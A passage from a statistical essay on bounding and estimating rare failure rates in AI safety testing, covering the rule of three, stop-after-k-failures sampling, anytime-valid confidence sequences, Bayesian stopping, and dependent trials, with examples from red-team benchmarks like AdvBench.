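Suppose the test reaches its cap of 53,200 trials without a failure. The estimate is zero, but many rates above zero could easily have produced the same result. If the rate were q, all n trials would pass with probability (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability has fallen to 5%, because any higher rate would have made a clean run less likely still. In general it solves

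(1 − q)^n = δ, which gives q = 1 − δ^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln δ. For small q, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, so q ≈ ln(1/δ)/n. At δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is 2.996. Rounding this to 3 gives q ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 53,200 clean trials, the bound is 0.000056, or about 1 in 17,800.

The rule is most familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30, for interpreting reports of zero complications and for judging their own record with an operation that has not yet gone badly wrong. For smaller samples or other confidence levels, the exact formula is just as easy. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the same calculation to choose the size of small safety studies.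 Up to 31% of patients given a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin suffer permanent hearing loss. To conclude with 90% confidence that an additional treatment brings the rate below 31%, a study needs only seven patients, if none of them loses hearing.

If a test reaches its cap of M trials with j failures, where j is at least 1 but less than k, the upper bound is the failure rate at which j or fewer failures in M trials would have a probability of 5%. The stopping rule doesn't change this calculation, because a run with at most j failures never stops early and so has the same probability as in a test of M trials with no stopping rule. The bounds for a cap of 53,200 trials are as follows.

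| Failures at the cap, j | Estimate, j/M | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000056 |
| 1 | 0.000019 | 0.000089 |
| 5 | 0.000094 | 0.00020 |
| 10 | 0.00019 | 0.00032 |
| 20 | 0.00038 | 0.00055 |
| 41 | 0.00077 | 0.0010 |

The upper bound in the last row equals p_min, 1 in 1,000, because we chose the cap to give a 5% chance of 41 or fewer failures at that rate. The 95% upper bound for 41 failures is, by definition, the rate that gives this same 5% chance. After any unfinished test, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p_min.

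The 95% guarantee applies to all tests run under the plan, including those that finish. If the true rate is 0.0011, only about 1% of tests end short, but all of those give an upper bound below the true rate. A laboratory that published only its unfinished tests would therefore mislead readers, even if it calculated each bound correctly. The guarantee also holds only if the tester fixes the cap in advance. Extending an unfinished test until the bound looks better, then calculating as though the final length had been planned, would void it.

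These bounds are one-sided, with the whole 5% on the upper side. An interval with a lower limit as well usually puts 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper limit for a clean run from about 3/n to 3.7/n. The lower limit for a clean run is zero, because a run without failures can show that failures are rare but not that they are possible. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled a language model's answers to a single prompt. At a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is), they found no harmful answers, so the 99% interval started at zero. At a temperature of 1.0 they found four, and the limits jumped when a harmful answer appeared.

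### An upper bound is not an estimate

Reporting the upper bound as the failure rate can overstate how often failures happen. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes how regulators' guidance tells companies to use the rule of three when a side effect comes to light only after a drug is on sale. The company derives a frequency category from 3/n, where n is the number of patients in its earlier studies. The review warns that this can make a side effect that nobody saw in those studies look more common than it is. A drug tested on 300 people would have an upper bound of 1 in 100 for every such side effect, however rare.

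Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that using 95% bounds in this way can mislead when the bounds are used in further calculations. Suppose a tester scores the same 53,200 trials for 100 different kinds of failure and sees no failures. Each kind has an upper bound of 0.000056, and adding the 100 bounds gives a combined rate of 0.0056, or 5,600 failures in a million uses. But no trial failed in any way, so the upper bound for failures of all kinds together is still 0.000056.

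They recommend a Bayesian analysis instead. The tester expresses what is already known about the rate as a probability distribution, the *prior*, and updates it with the results. But someone has to choose the prior, and with no failures that choice matters a great deal. Winkler and colleagues point out that even priors meant to express ignorance can disagree with one another. After 53,200 clean trials, a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an average rate of about 1 in 53,000, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that. An upper bound needs no prior, which is a good reason to publish it, as long as nobody mistakes it for the most likely rate.

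### How much evidence a clean result gives

Most published safety tests of language models use far fewer than 53,200 trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much can be learned when such a test ends without a failure. The paper is a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company laboratory. It concerns red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and its main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts.

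Kaur compares two hypotheses, a higher failure rate and one half as large. If the rates are 0.001 and 0.0005, a model passes all 520 trials with probability 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower. The ratio of these probabilities, called the *likelihood ratio*, is 0.77, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44% after 520 passes.

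If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. Kaur therefore considers a benchmark of 520 prompts adequate for failures that happen about once in 100 trials. At that rate, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and 458 are enough for a clean result to have a likelihood ratio of 0.1. These requirements rise to 2,995 and 4,602 prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and to 29,956 and 46,049 at 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight suites in Kaur's comparison has 2,100 prompts. Whatever failure rate is being tested, 520 clean trials support an upper bound of 0.57%, or 1 in 174. Kaur urges laboratories to publish that bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs.

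The preprint also compares a clean result with a single failure in 520 trials. For distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from 0.05%, the single failure is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54 in favour of the higher rate. For distinguishing 1% from 0.5%, the clean result is 1.4 times as strong, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Both results then favour the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time would produce about five failures in 520 trials, and one is fewer than expected.

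Kaur also argues that a clean benchmark can't certify safety against the rarest harms. If nobody can run more than 100,000 trials, a clean result can't shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by even a factor of two once the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000. The arithmetic is right, but the ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and a test that runs until it finds 388 failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000 already exceeds it, taking about 388,000 trials on average. A larger budget would let clean results distinguish lower rates, but there would still be rates too low to distinguish. With 53,200 clean trials, roughly a hundred times as many as AdvBench provides, the likelihood ratio is again 0.77 when the two rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000.

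These figures all assume that the trials are nearly independent, as Kaur acknowledges. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Seeing no failures on 520 such prompts is therefore weaker evidence than the formulas imply, and the true upper bound on the failure rate is higher than 1 in 174.

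## Computing the estimate and its interval after stopping

When the k-th failure arrives at trial N, the tester uses k and N to compute an estimate and an interval. Suppose the 42nd failure comes at trial 40,000. The obvious estimate is 42/40,000, or 0.00105. On average this ratio is slightly too high, and interval formulas designed for a fixed number of trials don't quite fit a test that always ends on a failure. Both errors matter little at 42 failures but are large at one or two.

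### Bias

The estimate k/N is too high on average because N is in the denominator, so a run that ends early raises the estimate more than a run that ends equally late lowers it. For example, if a test stops at the second failure and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, N averages 2,000. A run that ends 1,000 trials early gives an estimate of 0.002, which is 0.001 too high. A run that ends 1,000 trials late gives 0.00067, which is only 0.00033 too low.

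Leaving out the last trial, which is a failure by design, removes the bias and gives the estimate (k − 1)/(N − 1). Given N, the other k − 1 failures are equally likely to be anywhere among the first N − 1 trials, so the first trial is a failure with probability (k − 1)/(N − 1). The average of this probability over all possible values of N is the overall probability that the first trial fails, which is p. This argument holds only when k is at least 2.

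For rare failures, k/N is about k/(k − 1) times as large as the unbiased estimate, so it has a relative upward bias of about 1/(k − 1). An inequality in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* implies that the bias is never larger than 1/(k − 1). The bias is 2.4% at k = 42 and nearly 100% at k = 2. At k = 1 it depends on p. When p is 1 in 1,000, the estimate 1/N is on average 6.9 times the true rate.

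In a single test with k = 42, a bias of 2.4% hardly matters. The same paper's bound on the variance of (k − 1)/(N − 1) implies a relative standard deviation of at most about 1/√(k − 2), or 16%. Bias matters more when many short tests are averaged, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias. If a developer tests 200 kinds of failure, stops each test at the second failure and averages the 200 values of k/N, the result will be about twice the true average. Averaging (k − 1)/(N − 1) instead will give a result close to the true average, although each individual estimate will still be very poor, with a standard deviation of 2.4 times the true rate when that rate is 1 in 1,000.

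The guarantee for k = 42 was proved for the estimate k/N. A tester who prefers the unbiased estimate, (k − 1)/(N − 1), loses nothing when failures are rare, because nearly all the risk is of overestimating and the unbiased estimate is smaller than k/N. In the example it is 41/39,999, or 0.001025.

### The exact interval

The 95% interval leaves out the rates at which so short or so long a run would have been unlikely, with 2.5% on each side. If the k-th failure came at trial n, then

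- the lower limit is the rate at which P(N ≤ n) = 2.5%, which means that n trials contain at least k failures 2.5% of the time;
- the upper limit is the rate at which P(N ≥ n) = 2.5%, which means that the first n − 1 trials contain at most k − 1 failures 2.5% of the time.

Both are binomial tails, and standard software can solve for the rate with the beta distribution. The lower limit is the 2.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k. For k = 42 and n = 40,000, the interval runs from 0.000757 to 0.00139. On average, 40,000 trials would contain about 30 failures at the lower limit and about 56 at the upper limit.

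When failures are rare, pN has nearly a gamma distribution with parameter k, the distribution that GBAS produces exactly. For k = 42, the 2.5% and 97.5% points of this distribution are 30.27 and 55.62, so the interval is 30.27/N to 55.62/N. With N = 40,000, this agrees with the exact calculation to three significant figures. Whatever N is, the interval runs from 28% below k/N to 32% above it, so the tester knows its relative width before the first trial.

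This interval is much narrower than the planned tolerance. If k/N lies within 50% of the true rate, the true rate lies between (k/N)/1.5 and (k/N)/0.5, or between 0.0007 and 0.0021 in the example. The tolerance is a guarantee made before the test, and it is conservative for k = 42. After the test, the exact interval is better to report.

A cap on the number of trials doesn't change the interval for a test that finishes, because every unfinished test counts as a longer one. Tests that reach the cap before finishing need the bounds for unfinished tests.

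### Treating N as if it had been fixed

Many testers will put k and N into software that assumes a fixed number of trials. The standard exact interval from such software (the Clopper–Pearson interval) has the correct lower limit. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which N trials contain at most k failures 2.5% of the time, whereas the correct limit uses at most k − 1 failures in N − 1 trials. The fixed-n formula therefore counts one failure too many for the upper limit. A tester with only fixed-n software can get the correct interval by computing the lower limit from all N trials and the upper limit from the first N − 1.

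The table shows how the size of these errors depends on k when failures are rare.

| Failures, k | Average excess of k/N | Correct 95% interval, as multiples of k/N | Excess of the fixed-n upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590% (at 1 in 1,000) | 0.025 to 3.69 | 51% |
| 2 | 100% | 0.12 to 2.79 | 30% |
| 5 | 25% | 0.32 to 2.05 | 14% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.48 to 1.71 | 8% |
| 42 | 2.4% | 0.72 to 1.32 | 2% |
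| 388 | 0.3% | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.2% |

The mistake is at least conservative, because it raises the upper limit and so widens the interval. In the example, the upper limit would be 0.00142 instead of 0.00139. But someone who stops at the first failure would report an upper limit one and a half times the correct value.

### The best that any estimator can do

Some other function of N might stay within tolerance more often than the estimates above. Mendo and Hernando's *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* gives the limit mentioned earlier, which is the highest confidence that any estimate can guarantee for a given k, even with extra randomness.

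To see why there has to be a limit, take a tolerance of 50% and the rates 1 in 1,000, 1 in 3,000, 1 in 9,000 and so on. Estimates within 50% of the first rate lie between 0.0005 and 0.0015, and those within 50% of the second lie between 0.00017 and 0.0005. These ranges meet but do not overlap, so the estimate the tester reports for a given N can be right for only one of the rates (apart from the shared endpoints). Assigning each N to the rate that makes it most likely gives the highest average chance of success, and no estimate can beat that average at every rate in the list.

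In general, let the tolerance allow estimates from p/μ₂ to pμ₁, and let M = μ₁μ₂. For a tolerance of 50%, μ₁ is 1.5, μ₂ is 2 and M is 3. The ceiling is the probability that a gamma variable with parameter k falls between

k ln M / (M − 1) and kM ln M / (M − 1).

The estimate that attains it is Ω/(N + 1), where Ω = k ln M / (μ₂ − 1/μ₁). For k ≥ 5, the proof that the estimate attains it at every rate requires M ln M/(M − 1) to be at least (k + √k + 1)/k, so the proof doesn't cover tolerances that are too tight for the number of failures. This condition is sufficient, but the authors don't claim that it is necessary.

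With a tolerance of 50%, the ceiling is 94.9% for 13 failures and 95.7% for 14. The smallest k that can give 95% confidence is therefore 14, compared with 17 for GBAS and 42 for the tail bounds. The tester would report 11.5/(N + 1), which is on average about 11% below the true rate. Shifting the estimate down this far makes it stay within tolerance most often, because the gamma distribution is skewed and the shift balances the two kinds of error. At a tolerance of 10%, the optimum is about 382 failures, barely fewer than the 385 that GBAS needs. Mendo and Hernando make a similar comparison at 90% confidence and a tolerance of 40%. Their estimate needs 16 failures, (k − 1)/N needs 17, and Chen's sufficient condition for k/N gives 46.

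The same theorem gives the interval with the smallest ratio of upper to lower limit. For 42 failures at 95% confidence, that ratio is 1.836, compared with 1.838 for the ordinary exact interval, so the ordinary interval is good enough. A tester who uses k = 14 relies on the trials being independent with a constant failure rate, while the proof for k = 42 uses weaker assumptions.

Comparing two systems requires two such tests. *Efficient estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms* (2026) applies the stop-after-k rule to two populations at once and gives unbiased estimates of the ratio p₁/p₂. The mean squared relative error of these estimates stays below a chosen target for every pair of rates. A developer could use this method to estimate how many times more often a new model fails than the old one.

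### Stopping at will

Everything above assumes that the tester fixed k in advance. In practice, people watch the results and stop when the answer looks clear or the money runs out. Ordinary intervals do not allow for this, because their 95% coverage is calculated for a single analysis at a planned stopping point.

Suppose a tester wants to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 trials. After every trial, the tester computes the ordinary 95% upper bound, and stops as soon as it drops below 0.001. That happens after 2,995 trials with no failures, about 4,740 with one, 6,290 with two, 7,750 with three and 9,150 with four. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, every such stop is a mistake. The probability of having stopped by mistake is 5% by the first of these points, 7.6% by the second and almost 12% by the fifth. It rises because each point gives the tester another chance to stop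 wrongly, even though each bound is correct on its own.

The chance that the interval misses the true rate keeps rising for as long as the tester is willing to continue. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, cite the general result that someone who checks a p-value continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Random fluctuations in the average shrink as trials accumulate, but they keep reaching new extremes when measured in standard errors, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side will eventually miss the true rate.

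A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each trial, and with probability at least 1 − δ every one of them contains the true value. The interval at whatever moment the tester chooses to stop therefore contains the true value with at least that probability.

The simplest way to build one is to divide δ among the trials. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, assigns an error probability of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) to the interval after trial n. These probabilities sum to δ over all n. Hoeffding's inequality, the source of the fixed-n formula for absolute error, then gives a half-width of √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)). After 100,000 trials at δ = 0.05, this half-width is 0.0117, compared with 0.0043 for a single planned look.

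Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses a narrower interval of the same type. The system draws repeated answers to one question and replies only once it has established that the probability of a hallucination (a fluent but false answer) is below a set budget. The half-width is

√( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ),

which comes to 0.0057 after 100,000 trials. Mohandas claims, citing earlier work, that the intervals hold for all n at once. Hoeffding's inequality lets this half-width fail at trial n with probability up to δ/log₂(2n), however, and these allowances add up to far more than δ, so they don't establish the claim. The reported experiments are hard to square with the formula as well. With a budget of 40%, it can't approve a question before the 17th answer, even if none of them is false, but Mohandas reports an average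 of 9.3 answers for easy questions, all of which the system approved.

Even if the claim holds, such an interval is too wide to be useful for rare failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would run from 0 to 0.0067 after 100,000 trials and about 100 failures. Reaching a half-width of 0.0005 takes about 14 million trials. The interval is this wide because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a pass/fail trial can have, which is 1/4 and occurs when the failure rate is one half. The formula doesn't use the actual variance, which is about 0.001 here, or 250 times smaller.

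### Confidence sequences for small rates

The constructions that do adapt to small rates treat testing as a series of bets. For each candidate rate q, imagine a gambler who believes that the true rate is some other number, θ, and starts with a fortune of 1. When a trial fails, the fortune is multiplied by θ/q, and when it passes, by (1 − θ)/(1 − q). If q is the true rate, the average multiplier is

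q · θ/q + (1 − q) · (1 − θ)/(1 − q) = 1,

so the game is fair and the gambler can't expect to profit from it. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that a fortune in a fair game ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The tester discards q once its gambler has reached 20, at δ = 0.05. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being discarded, so the rates that remain after each trial form a confidence sequence.

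The multipliers are likelihood ratios, so the effect of a failure on the gambler's fortune depends on the ratio of the two rates rather than their difference. A failure is twice as likely at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2,000, so it doubles the fortune of a gambler who bets on the first rate against the second, even though the rates differ by only 0.0005. This is why the intervals shrink in proportion to the rate when failures are rare.

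The tester doesn't know which θ to bet on. A gambler who bets that failures never happen (θ = 0) reaches 20 after n clean trials once (1 − q)ⁿ falls to 5%, which reproduces the rule of three, but loses everything at the first failure. The usual remedy is to split the starting fortune among many values of θ and add up the results, because a mixture of fair games is still a fair game. The next table compares the methods for 42 failures in 40,000 trials at 95% confidence. The bets split the starting fortune according to the Jeffreys prior, which gives small rates extra weight.

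| Method | When the tester may stop | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact interval | At the 42nd failure, as planned | 0.00076 to 0.00139 |
| Bets on many rates | At any time | 0.00052 to 0.00187 |
| Hoeffding, half-width used for hallucinations | At any time, if the claim holds | 0 to 0.010 |
| Hoeffding, error divided as 1/n² | At any time | 0 to 0.019 |

The freedom to stop at any time roughly doubles the width of the interval, so a tester who can commit to a value of k has no reason to accept the wider interval. Still, the betting interval excludes zero and gives the failure rate to within a factor of about two, while both Hoeffding intervals include zero.

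Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe the same trade-off in general terms. Confidence sequences built from inequalities like Hoeffding's have explicit formulas for their width but can be conservative, while betting sequences are narrower but usually have no such formula. They estimate a new model's score on a fixed set of questions, using older models' records to choose each next question. On some datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random did at least as well as their more elaborate rules.

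*CELEUS* (2026) also applies betting to a fixed pool of questions. It selects the questions whose results are hardest to predict and fills in the others with a cheaper model's predictions, correcting for both so that the estimate stays unbiased. In experiments it reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated questions than the alternatives. To extend the estimate from the pool to the wider population that the questions represent, the method adds a Hoeffding margin based on the size of the pool, which is a weakness when failures are rare. With 100,000 questions and half of a 5% error probability allocated to this step, the margin alone is 0.0047 on each side, however many questions the tester evaluates.

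Two other tools use bets to reach a decision instead of estimating a rate. Zhou and colleagues let an auditor use earlier results to choose each case while searching for a group of inputs on which the model performs badly. Their test can reach a conclusion after as few as 20 cases. Because the auditor searches for hard cases, the results aren't reliable evidence of average performance, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim they are.

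*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session will bring a kind of failure that testers haven't seen before. This probability is smaller than the failure rate, and it falls during the test as testers discover more kinds. A developer can check the bound after every session and stop when it is low enough. Without the extra terms that account for the changing probability, the paper's betting method would give an upper bound of about 4.5/n after n trials with no failures, so continuous checking makes the bound about 50% larger than 3/n.

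### The Bayesian view

Bayesian statisticians reject the premise that the stopping rule matters. Suppose that two testers each see 42 failures in 40,000 trials. One had planned 40,000 trials, and the other had planned to stop at the 42nd failure. The probability of the first result is

C(40,000, 42) · p⁴² (1 − p)³⁹'⁹⁵⁸,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b trials out of a. The probability of the second has C(39,999, 41) in front instead, because the last failure has a fixed place. The two expressions differ only by a constant that doesn't contain p. When a Bayesian updates a prior with either result, the final rescaling to a total of 1 removes the constant, so both testers end with the same updated distribution, the *posterior*. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, their 95% interval is 0.00078 to 0.00142.

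This is the Stopping Rule Principle, and *Knowing When to Stop* gives it as a main reason for taking a Bayesian approach. Its appeal is that the trials are the same in both cases, so it seems odd for the evidence in them to depend on what the tester would have done if the results had been different. It also lets a tester who loses track of the original plan, or never had one, analyse the data.

Frequentists reply by pointing to *coverage*, the proportion of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate. A Bayesian who starts with the uniform prior and stops when the posterior probability of a rate below 1 in 1,000 reaches 95% will stop at almost exactly the same points as the tester who watched the upper bound, such as 2,994 trials with no failures or about 4,740 with one. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, this Bayesian also has an almost 12% chance of wrongly approving the model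 within 9,150 trials.

The Bayesian can answer that the 95% is an average over the prior, not a guarantee for each possible rate. If the rates of many models were spread as the prior assumes, at least 95% of the models approved would have rates below 1 in 1,000, whatever the stopping rule. That is correct, and it may be the more useful guarantee for someone who trusts the prior. But it doesn't protect a regulator dealing with a developer whose models all have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, since every approval would then be wrong. For a new kind of system that has rarely failed, nobody has much basis for a prior, which favours a guarantee that holds for every possible rate.

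Jeffreys' method of choosing a neutral prior makes a Bayesian analysis depend on the stopping rule, because it derives the prior from how informative the planned experiment would be at each rate. The prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) for a fixed number of trials and to 1/(p√(1 − p)) for the stop-after-k rule. With the second prior, the Bayesian interval after 42 failures is practically identical to the exact interval above.

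*Knowing When to Stop* applies the Bayesian position at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its width-based stopping rule uses a hierarchical model, in which each question has its own success rate, estimated partly from the other questions in the same task. In nine validation settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, the software would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials, changing the scores by 0.006 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simulation with moderately varied questions, however, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The author, Toby Pilditch, attributes this to the model's calibration in small samples, so the shortfall doesn't measure the harm done by early stopping. He also states that the software guarantees the interval's width but not its coverage.

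A tester who already has Bayesian software can use it to compute a 95% confidence sequence by keeping every rate whose posterior density is more than one-twentieth of its prior density. This works because, when the gamblers' starting fortune is split according to the prior, their total fortune against a rate q equals the prior density at q divided by the posterior density at q. This method gives the betting interval of 0.00052 to 0.00187 in the table. The interval covers the true rate with 95% probability at any stopping time, whether or not the prior is right, although a poor prior makes it wider.

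## What the count measures when earlier trials affect later ones

If earlier trials can affect later ones, the single failure rate p used so far may not describe the system. For example, an agent that keeps notes between tasks may repeat a mistake it wrote down. A single rate may also not apply if a provider changes the model during the test. Each trial still has a *conditional failure rate*, p_t, which is the probability that trial t fails given everything that happened before it, including the earlier results and any other facts already fixed by then, such as the contents of the agent's notes.

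p_t can change from trial to trial even when the prompts come from an ordinary list. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do. If the tester picks at random from the whole list each time, p_t is 0.001 on every trial. If the tester picks only from the prompts not yet used, p_t also starts at 0.001, but it drops after each failure, rises slightly after each pass, and is zero after the tenth failure, so a tester waiting for 42 failures would never reach that number.

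### Why a constant rate means independence

The guarantee that Gajek and colleagues prove for k = 42 requires only that the expected score on the next trial, given the past, is the same every time. Scores can meet this condition without being independent, but pass/fail results that meet it are always independent, so the guarantee does not cover dependent pass/fail trials.

The expected score of a pass/fail trial is the probability that it fails, so the assumption means that p_t always equals some constant p. The probability of any sequence of results is a product of conditional probabilities. For pass, fail, pass it is (1 − p) · p · (1 − p), the same as for independent trials, and this match holds for every other sequence. Trials with a constant p_t are therefore independent, so if pass/fail trials are dependent, p_t must vary.

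The assumption is weaker than independence only when scores can fall between 0 and 1, because earlier scores can then change the spread of the next score without changing its average. Gajek and colleagues wanted the weaker assumption for adaptive importance sampling, a simulation method that uses earlier samples to decide where to sample next. For pass/fail trials, the assumption is equivalent to independence, so it is no reason to prefer a rule that needs 42 failures to GBAS, which needs 17.

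### The average rate over the run

The count still measures something when p_t moves. GBAS gives the cleanest way to see what. Each trial adds an exponential time, A_t, to the GBAS clock, and Huber showed that with a constant rate, p times the final reading has a gamma distribution with parameter k. When the rate moves, we can multiply each random time by the rate for its own trial and add up the results:

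p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … + p_N A_N.

This sum has exactly the same gamma distribution, however p_t depends on the past, provided that failures keep coming until the k-th.

Huber doesn't state this, but it follows from a standard theorem about *point processes*, which are random sequences of events in time. Suppose again that trials happen at random times, one per unit of time on average. The failures then form a point process whose rate at any moment is the p_t of the next trial. Suppose also that a second clock runs at a speed equal to this rate. The waits between failures on this clock are independent and exponential with mean 1, by the random time change theorem as stated in *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025). The clock advances by p_t A_t between one trial and the next, so its reading at the k-th failure is the sum above. That reading is also the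 sum of k of these waits, so it has the gamma distribution.

Financial modellers use the theorem to check a model of the rate of trades. They compute the second clock's readings from the modelled rate and see whether the waits between trades on that clock look exponential. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) does this for electricity trading, where one order makes others more likely, and notes that the theorem applies to any conditional rate without modification. A tester of rare failures doesn't know the rates, so can't compute the second clock's reading, but does know the distribution of that reading.

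A short calculation confirms the result for one failure. The Laplace transform of a random quantity Y is the average of e^(−sY), and it determines the distribution of Y. For an exponential time with mean 1 it is 1/(1 + s), and for p times such a time it is 1/(1 + sp). Suppose that the next trial has rate p. It adds pA to the sum. With probability p it fails and the wait is over. With probability 1 − p it passes, and if the claim is right for the trials that follow, the rest of the wait has transform 1/(1 + s). The transform of the whole wait is then

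[p + (1 − p)/(1 + s)] / (1 + sp) = 1/(1 + s),

because the bracket equals (1 + sp)/(1 + s). The rate p has cancelled, so it doesn't matter what the past made it. (This shows only that the claim is consistent from one trial to the next. The theorem supplies the proof.)

Dividing the sum by the clock's reading, R = A₁ + … + A_N, gives an average of the rates met during the run, weighted by the random times. The GBAS estimate is (k − 1)/R, so its ratio to this average is k − 1 divided by a gamma variable, as in the independent case. Waiting for 388 failures still gives 95% confidence that the estimate is within 10% of its target, but the target is now this average instead of a fixed p. With R in place of N, the interval for 42 failures runs from 30.27/R to 55.62/R and contains the weighted average with 95% probability.

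### The same guarantee without random times

The plain ratio k/N has a similar guarantee for the plain average, (p₁ + … + p_N)/N. The proof adapts the weighting argument that gave k = 42. Let S be the number of failures so far and T the sum of the conditional rates so far, and follow the quantity

(1 + ε)^S · e^(−εT).

The quantity (1 + ε)^(failures so far) e^(−εT), where T is the sum of the trials' failure probabilities p_t so far, starts at 1. Each trial multiplies it, on average, by (1 + εp_t) e^(−εp_t), which is never more than 1, however p_t depends on earlier trials. Its average at the k-th failure is therefore at most 1. If that failure comes on trial N, the estimate k/N exceeds the average rate T/N by a fraction ε or more exactly when T is at most k/(1 + ε), and Markov's inequality then gives the same bound as for independent trials. Replacing ε with −ε does the same for an estimate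 that is too low, so dependence between trials never raises the number of failures required. After 42 failures, k/N is within 50% of the average rate over the run with at least 95% probability. Freedman (1973) proved an early inequality of this type in *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, showing that the sum of dependent variables between 0 and 1 is exponentially unlikely to end up far from the sum of their conditional expectations.

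A better reason for using k = 42 is that k/N estimates an ordinary average. The average that GBAS estimates can differ noticeably from the ordinary one if a few trials have very high rates. Forty trials that are certain to fail contribute exactly 40 to the ordinary sum, but their random times add up to 40 with a standard deviation of 6.3, or 16%. If p_t never exceeds 1 in 100, the corresponding standard deviation for a run that stops at 42 failures is about 1.5% or less, so the choice of average hardly matters.

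When every p_t is small, the random times are nearly unnecessary. Freedman (1974), in *The Poisson Approximation for Dependent Events*, shows that if dependent events have conditional probabilities that are all small and add up to roughly a constant, a, then the number of events that occur is approximately Poisson with parameter a, as it would be for independent rare events. The sum of the rates up to the k-th failure is therefore approximately gamma-distributed even without random times, so the thresholds and intervals computed from the gamma distribution are approximately right for the plain average too.

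All of this requires the k-th failure to arrive. By a classical result of Paul Lévy's, failures keep coming forever exactly when the p_t add up to infinity. If a system improves so fast that its rates have a finite sum, the wait may never end. Some versions of the time change theorem also require the rate to be above zero at every moment, but the version in *A test for dependence between two point processes on the real line* (2014) requires only that events never stop, so a system may have periods when it can't fail. Even a finite wait can be too long to be practical. Suppose an agent's failure rate starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves after each failure. The 42nd failure will certainly come, but it takes 4.4 quadrillion trials on average.

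### The rates that people want to know

People usually use the average rate over a test run to estimate some other rate. A company may want the long-run rate the system would have if it kept working as it did in the test, the rate for a new user who starts from scratch, or the rate after testing ends and the developer has acted on the results. These rates can all differ from the average and from one another.

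Suppose the agent that keeps notes fails once in 2,000 trials until its twentieth failure, by which time its notes contain a harmful shortcut, and once in 500 trials from then on. The first 20 failures take 40,000 trials on average and the next 22 take 11,000. A run of that length gives an estimate of 42/51,000, or 0.00082, which is also the average rate over the run. This estimate is 65% above the rate of 0.0005 that a new user faces with a copy that has no notes, and 59% below the long-run rate of 0.002, although the test has met its 50% guarantee. The rate after testing is 0.0005 if the developer deletes the notes, 0.002 if the developer keeps them, and could be anything if the developer retrains the agent on the 42 failures.

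A longer test does not help, because the average failure rate changes with the length of the test. Waiting for 388 failures from the same agent takes about 224,000 trials, and the average rate over that run is 0.0017. The second estimate is more precise, but it measures a different quantity. Two testers who chose different values of k could compare their results directly if the trials were independent, but with this agent their results would appear to contradict each other even though both were right.

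No estimate computed from the test record can close the gap without further assumptions. Two systems could have the same conditional failure rates up to the k-th failure, after which one never fails again and the other always does. Every possible test record has the same probability under both, so the record cannot distinguish them. The same problem arises when estimating the failure rate for a new user. Suppose a provider randomly assigns each account one of two versions of a model, one that never fails and one that fails once in 100 trials on average. A tester with a single account has a 50% chance of getting the safe version and seeing no failures in 10,000 trials. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300, while the chance that a new user's first trial fails is 1 in 200.

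The bound holds for the tester's own account, where the failure rate was zero throughout. To apply it to other accounts, the tester needs to know how the accounts relate to one another, and must get that knowledge from the design of the test, for instance by opening a new account for each trial.

### Intervals when the tester may stop at any time

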